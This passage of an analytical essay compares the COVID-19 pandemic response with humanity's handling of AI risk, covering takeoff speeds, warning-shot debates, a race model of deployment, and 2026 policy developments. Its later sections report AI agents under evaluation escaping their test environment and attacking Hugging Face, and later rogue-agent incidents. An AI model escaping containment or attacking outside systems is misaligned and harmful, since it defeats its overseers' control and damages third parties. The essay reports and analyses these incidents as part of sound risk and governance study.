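When the same argument came up in another discussion, a respondent agreed that neither scenario is strictly easier, since some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* still favours slow takeoff on balance. The objection strengthens Krakovna's worry about institutions, because they would have to hold back dangerous systems as well as notice them, but it does not show that slow takeoff is worse overall.

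### Strong reactions at the last moment

Krakovna's comparison focuses on what went wrong, but Shah noted that humanity's response in 2020 also seemed to have cut deaths to a fraction of what they could have been. Someone reasoning only from this precedent should predict that people will suffer some bad effects from AI but avert the worst ones, including extinction. Shah did not accept this reasoning himself, but offered it as a reply to people who list civilisation's failures and conclude that alignment will fail too.

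*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a post published on 13 June 2020, develops the more hopeful side of the comparison. ("X-risks" are existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future.) It accepts Krakovna's lessons about poor planning but notes that many pessimistic forecasts were also wrong. On 1 March, Wei Dai predicted between 190 and 760 million deaths. British government advisers were nearly certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than they expected.

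The author's explanation was that people and governments, even when they have planned badly for an imminent danger, react to it more strongly than forecasters had assumed. The author called this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, after a joke in a Terry Pratchett novel that roughly means "we who are about to die don't want to".

The evidence comes from R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 3, one case leads to about 59,000 in the tenth round of infection. If R is 1, new cases stay level, and if it is 0.7, a thousand cases lead to about 28 in the tenth round. By the post's figures, R was between 3 and 4 at first but fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 during European lockdowns. In the United States, which had little national coordination, it stayed close to 1. The author suggested that people were behaving like a thermostat, staying at home when cases rose and going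 out again when cases fell.

Behaviour explains only part of the forecasters' error, because early estimates of how many patients would need hospital treatment were also too high. But those estimates cannot explain why so many people expected lockdowns to be impossible or ineffective.

The author imagined a slow takeoff following the same pattern. Warning signs grow over a couple of years, people learn little from smaller disasters, and officials say there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change suddenly and governments restrict AI development, either just before the crisis or just too late. Whether they act in time depends on the danger as well as the reaction. The author thought the measures of March 2020 would have suppressed a virus with an initial R of 1.5 to 2 but would have been hopeless against one with an R of 8.

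Readers of the post saw problems with relying on such a reaction. One pointed out that people had a selfish reason to stay home early, because it protected them as well as everyone else. An AI company that stops work may just lose its place to a rival. Another reader argued that a late ban on AI development might last only a few years, because better algorithms would let developers achieve more with the computing power they already had.

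To respond like a thermostat, governments also need a way to measure the danger. During the pandemic, they could follow daily cases and hospital admissions and see within weeks whether a measure was working. The danger from AI may not show up in any figure that rises so visibly. Acting late may also be worse with AI. Late lockdowns still saved many lives, but a ban may save nobody if an uncontrollable system is already at large.

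### When does the comparison apply?

Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech, in *Learning from crisis*, a series of posts from 2022, set limits on the comparison. Kulveit had left AI alignment work for a full year to help with the response to COVID-19. In their view, lessons from the pandemic could transfer to a risk under these conditions:

- The crisis unfolds over weeks or years, not seconds or hours.
- Governments have some role in it.
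- The risk is at least partly visible.
- The general population is engaged in some way.

The comparison is therefore most useful for a gradual takeoff in which governments struggle to understand events but can still act. It is of little use if an AI system improves itself and escapes control within hours. One reader described a scenario of that kind, in which nothing looks unusual until it is too late, and asked for an example that met the conditions. Examples in the reply included companies that gradually hand their decisions to AI, and an AI system for cyberattacks that causes a major disaster and prompts the world to react.

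Judged by these conditions, Barnett's objection does not rule out the pandemic as a model. A gradual takeoff would probably meet the first condition, and it would also meet the third if AI's effects are as obvious as he expects. His point about visibility still counts against Krakovna's expectation that consensus will come late. Her household robot example is a plausible reply, but it does not prove her case. Shah's objection about novel problems does not excuse the response in 2020, as he accepted. His objection about time still holds, but it is weaker, because years of warning help only if something makes people use them.

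His strongest point is about prevention. All four conditions describe a crisis that has already begun, and the pandemic provides plenty of evidence about how institutions behave in one. But alignment researchers hope to do most of their work before AI systems cause a crisis. The closest parallel to that work is the neglected pandemic preparation before 2020, when the danger was well known but nothing forced anyone to act.

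## How has the comparison been used since, and do responses to AI warnings bear it out?

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, drew a harsher conclusion from the pandemic than Krakovna had. In early 2021 he had urged people in the effective altruism movement to do everything they could to make governments act sensibly on biological risks, as a practice run for AI. By October 2022 he thought the practice run had failed. He argued that if a pandemic could not bring about a ban on gain-of-function research, a warning shot (a harmful event, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger is real) would not bring about sane AI policy.

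Soares chose gain-of-function research as his example because it looked like an easy case. Public money often pays for the research, and he thought it had little support beyond a few researchers who found it interesting. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Krakovna had mostly asked whether governments act on warnings before a disaster, whereas Soares asked whether they act even after one. His example is weaker now that the United States has restricted federal funding for such research.

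### Can governments fail at the easier task and manage the harder one?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies AI forecasting, replied that the pandemic was only one example, and that governments are large and uneven, so they can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. He put the chance that governments would act sanely on AI at perhaps 10%, and suggested the repair of computers before 2000 and the ban on biological weapons as possible precedents.

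Another commenter, Mau, added that nuclear weapons have spread slowly. Governments have much stronger reasons to want a nuclear bomb than gain-of-function research, yet few have built one. LawrenceC answered that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and could pressure smaller states that relied on them for protection. Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's finding that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons had turned out to be of little use in modern warfare, and industry could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but AI is useful and very profitable.

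These precedents show that a government can fail at an easy task and still succeed at a harder one. But as the commenter Vaniver pointed out, failure at an easy task is still some evidence that a government will fail at a harder one. Also, none of the precedents involved giving up anything as valuable as AI.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, and Rohin Shah thought Soares was looking at the wrong institutions, because neither of them was counting on governments. Hubinger hoped that a warning shot would change the behaviour of AI companies that already worried about the risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Shah expected it to bring more work on alignment and make it easier to persuade companies to adopt particular safety techniques.

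### Two estimates

Two commenters estimated how much warning shots might help. The forecaster Eli Lifland, posting as elifland, multiplied four probabilities: that a warning shot happens (75%), that people concerned about alignment have a good plan for it (50%), that they have enough influence to carry it out (35%), and that the plan makes the difference between doom and a good future (5%). Thomas Larsen used three, so the table combines Lifland's two middle steps.

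| Step | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot happens | 75% | under 10% |
| People respond well | 17.5% | 80% |
| The response is enough | 5% | 70% |
| All three | 0.66% | under 5.6% |

Larsen's upper limit is more than eight times Lifland's figure, although Lifland thought a warning shot far more likely. The gap comes from the last step, where Lifland used 5%. If he had used 70%, his result would have been about 9%, above Larsen's limit.

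The two were also estimating slightly different things. Lifland assumed the world was heading for doom and estimated how likely a warning shot was to change that. Larsen estimated the chance that a warning shot comes and the response to it is sufficient for aligned general AI. His figure can therefore include futures that would have gone well anyway, which makes it higher.

Once a warning shot has happened, the first step is certain, which raises Lifland's figure only to about 0.9% but Larsen's to 56%. Larsen had expected a warning shot to make OpenAI shift most of its resources to alignment. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, doubted this enough to offer a bet.

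### Would a frightened company slow down?

Hubinger's and Shah's hope depends on whether a company that becomes more worried will slow down while its rivals continue. David Tan, a finance researcher, built a model in which it does not. In the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan imagines two players racing to deploy general AI. Let *V* be its value, *I* the cost of deploying it, *π* the chance that it is aligned, and *D* the cost to each player of a catastrophe. If the loser of the race gets nothing, the expected payoffs are:

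- Going first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Going second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The harm from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Each player wants to go first once *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however bad the catastrophe would be. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

Suppose that *I* is 1 and *π* is one half. Each player will deploy once *V* passes 2, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is above 12 if *D* is 10, or above 102 if *D* is 100. When *V* is between 2 and 12 in the first case, or 2 and 102 in the second, both players race to deploy a system that they expect to make them worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

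A warning shot that convinces everyone a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought therefore does not delay deployment. It can even speed up the race if each player believes its own system is safer than its rival's, because letting the rival deploy first then looks more dangerous. Tan makes an exception for a warning shot severe enough to make regulators change the payoffs, either by penalizing whoever deploys unsafe AI or by making the winner share the gains.

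Tan's model supports Krakovna's conclusion for a different reason. She blamed institutions for failing to use their warnings, but the players in Tan's model fully understand the danger and race anyway, so more competent institutions would not be enough.

But the result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys, with the same chance of disaster. If both can wait, waiting prevents the catastrophe. Tan cites a RAND Corporation model of the decision to enter the race, in which mutual restraint is stable once the expected harm from a catastrophe exceeds the benefit of going first. A warning shot may also change people's estimate of *π*. In Tan's formula, if *π* falls from one half to one quarter, the threshold for deployment rises from 2 to 4, because a system that will probably fail is worth less to its owner. So even in this model, evidence that alignment is harder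 than companies believed could delay them somewhat.

### The comparison reaches the public

In February 2026 the comparison reached a much larger audience. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, asked readers of *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) to think back to February 2020, when somebody stockpiling toilet paper would have seemed odd. He thought people were in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. Krakovna had also quoted the word "overblown" from the early pandemic.

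Shumer's advice was for individuals, however. He told readers to pay for the best AI models, practise with them for an hour a day, build up savings and be careful about new debt. He was mainly worried about the loss of office jobs, and part of the benefit of acting early was an advantage over colleagues who had not. Krakovna was writing about dangers that no household can prepare for by itself. Even if every reader had followed Shumer's advice, governments would have been no better prepared for a misaligned system.

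In *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), a reply under nearly the same headline, Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected to the comparison itself. They argued that an essay that opens with a pandemic that killed millions is bound to frighten people, and that frightened voters push legislators to restrict AI. They added that panicked behaviour was unwise even during the pandemic. They wanted tax credits for training workers and laws protecting people's right to use AI.

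By September the political writer Michael Lind had drawn the opposite lesson from COVID-19. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, subtitled "Rushed regulation is bad regulation", Lind (2026) argued that existing laws, with some changes, could deal with the dangers of AI. He thought regulators should treat AI as a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, not as a single technology.

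Chilson, Frazier and Lind were worried about overreaction, while Krakovna was worried about neglect. A government can do both, since one that neglects to prepare is more likely to have to improvise under pressure. Lind's complaint about rushed rules is compatible with Krakovna's case for preparing early, but he would disagree with her about whether the danger justifies new rules at all.

### Learning from incidents

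Krakovna expected institutions to learn poorly from weaker AI systems. A test of this came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

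OpenAI had smaller internal warnings beforehand. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the company missed several chances to spot the activity, beginning in late May, when an internal team noticed one of the agents misbehaving. This resembles Britain's handling of Exercise Cygnus, where officials had the evidence but did not act on it.

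After the attack OpenAI stopped training for two weeks, and on 18 August it announced better security and monitoring. On 20 September another agent escaped. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the August measures were not enough. OpenAI admitted to a gap in its controls and again stopped training its most advanced models.

Some things had improved. OpenAI took about two months to find and stop the attack, from the first signs in May to July. In September it published a technical report within five days. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reports that OpenAI had also begun to release incident reports under a new disclosure framework. This fits Krakovna's later view that institutions get better at handling the kinds of warnings they have seen before. But OpenAI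 was still catching up on older incidents. In October it disclosed four more, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that it had rated two of them "critical" yet had taken months to discover or disclose them.

It is less clear whether anyone has learned why the agents misbehaved. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that, to find the causes, outside investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data. For METR's August report, three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. Shah's optimism in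 2020 rested on researchers finding and fixing the causes of misalignment in weaker systems, which stronger containment does not do.

People can also draw the lesson too narrowly. Habryka predicted in 2022 that any AI warning shot would come with an explanation unrelated to AI in general, such as a bad chief executive. The day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, a security researcher said he strongly suspected a control failure in the company's testing laboratory. He may have been right, but a control failure would not explain why the agents attacked another company once they were out.

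### Acting on warnings

*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that AI safety researchers had warned of such incidents for years and that officials had often dismissed the warnings as hypothetical or alarmist. The Trump administration took office intending to remove the few federal AI rules. Up to that point, responses to AI warnings look much like responses to pandemic warnings in the years before COVID-19.

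But the US government changed course before the attack on Hugging Face. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed security officials and financial regulators. In early June President Trump ordered a classified process for testing the most advanced models. The order invited companies to submit models 30 days before release but ruled out compulsory licensing. Yet later that week the government imposed export controls on Mythos and a related model, Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. It lifted the controls two weeks later, when Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards. The government took about two months to respond to Mythos, roughly as long as Shah thought most institutions had taken in early 2020.

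Some states have gone further by passing binding laws. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of that threshold. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

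The European Union legislated earlier, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Peter Wallich, a former official at Britain's AI Security Institute, told Fortune that most existing rules don't cover AI that companies use internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, came from OpenAI's own tests.

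Hubinger's and Shah's prediction about companies has been fairly accurate. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Commenting on the essay, Stephen Downes, an education researcher, described the attack on Hugging Face as the "motivating incident". So a warning shot at one company seems to have influenced the head of another.

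Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no incident had prompted it. The delay is therefore weak evidence that warning shots work, though it shows a company in a race choosing to wait. According to a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to alignment and safety, the kind of shift Larsen had predicted at OpenAI.

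In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thought it did not go far enough. He argued that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, doubts that companies can do this job at all. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Amodei had compared METR's outside monitoring to bank supervision, and Karpf replied that bank regulators matter because the government can impose serious penalties.

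### Is there a consensus?

Concern grew quickly in the second half of 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. In early 2020, few would have expected the heads of rival companies to agree on this publicly.

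The White House did not join them. On 19 September Trump wrote that his government would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth and could deal with bad uses of AI through existing law. David Sacks, who had been his chief adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning it wanted complicated rules that smaller competitors could not meet. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks made the same charge against Amodei's November legislative proposals.

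This suspicion has no close parallel in the pandemic, when the epidemiologists who raised the alarm were not selling what they warned about. Many of the loudest warnings about AI come from companies that profit from it, and calling a model dangerous also advertises its power. The companies' conduct has sometimes added to the suspicion. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that in the week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Altman was in Washington to press for a speedy release of its latest model.

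The disagreement does not follow party lines as closely as Wei Dai had predicted. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, also emphasised using existing laws, although she did not rule out new ones. In February, Shumer found that most people were ignoring AI's effects, which Matthew Barnett had expected to be hard to ignore.

The attack on Hugging Face was not a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense either. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, did not expect the attack alone to bring regulation, but he thought it added to earlier shocks such as Mythos and that American regulators were becoming alarmed. That is closer to Katja Grace's account, in which concern builds gradually. By December 2026 concern had spread to the heads of the leading AI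 companies, but the federal government still had no binding safety rules for those companies.
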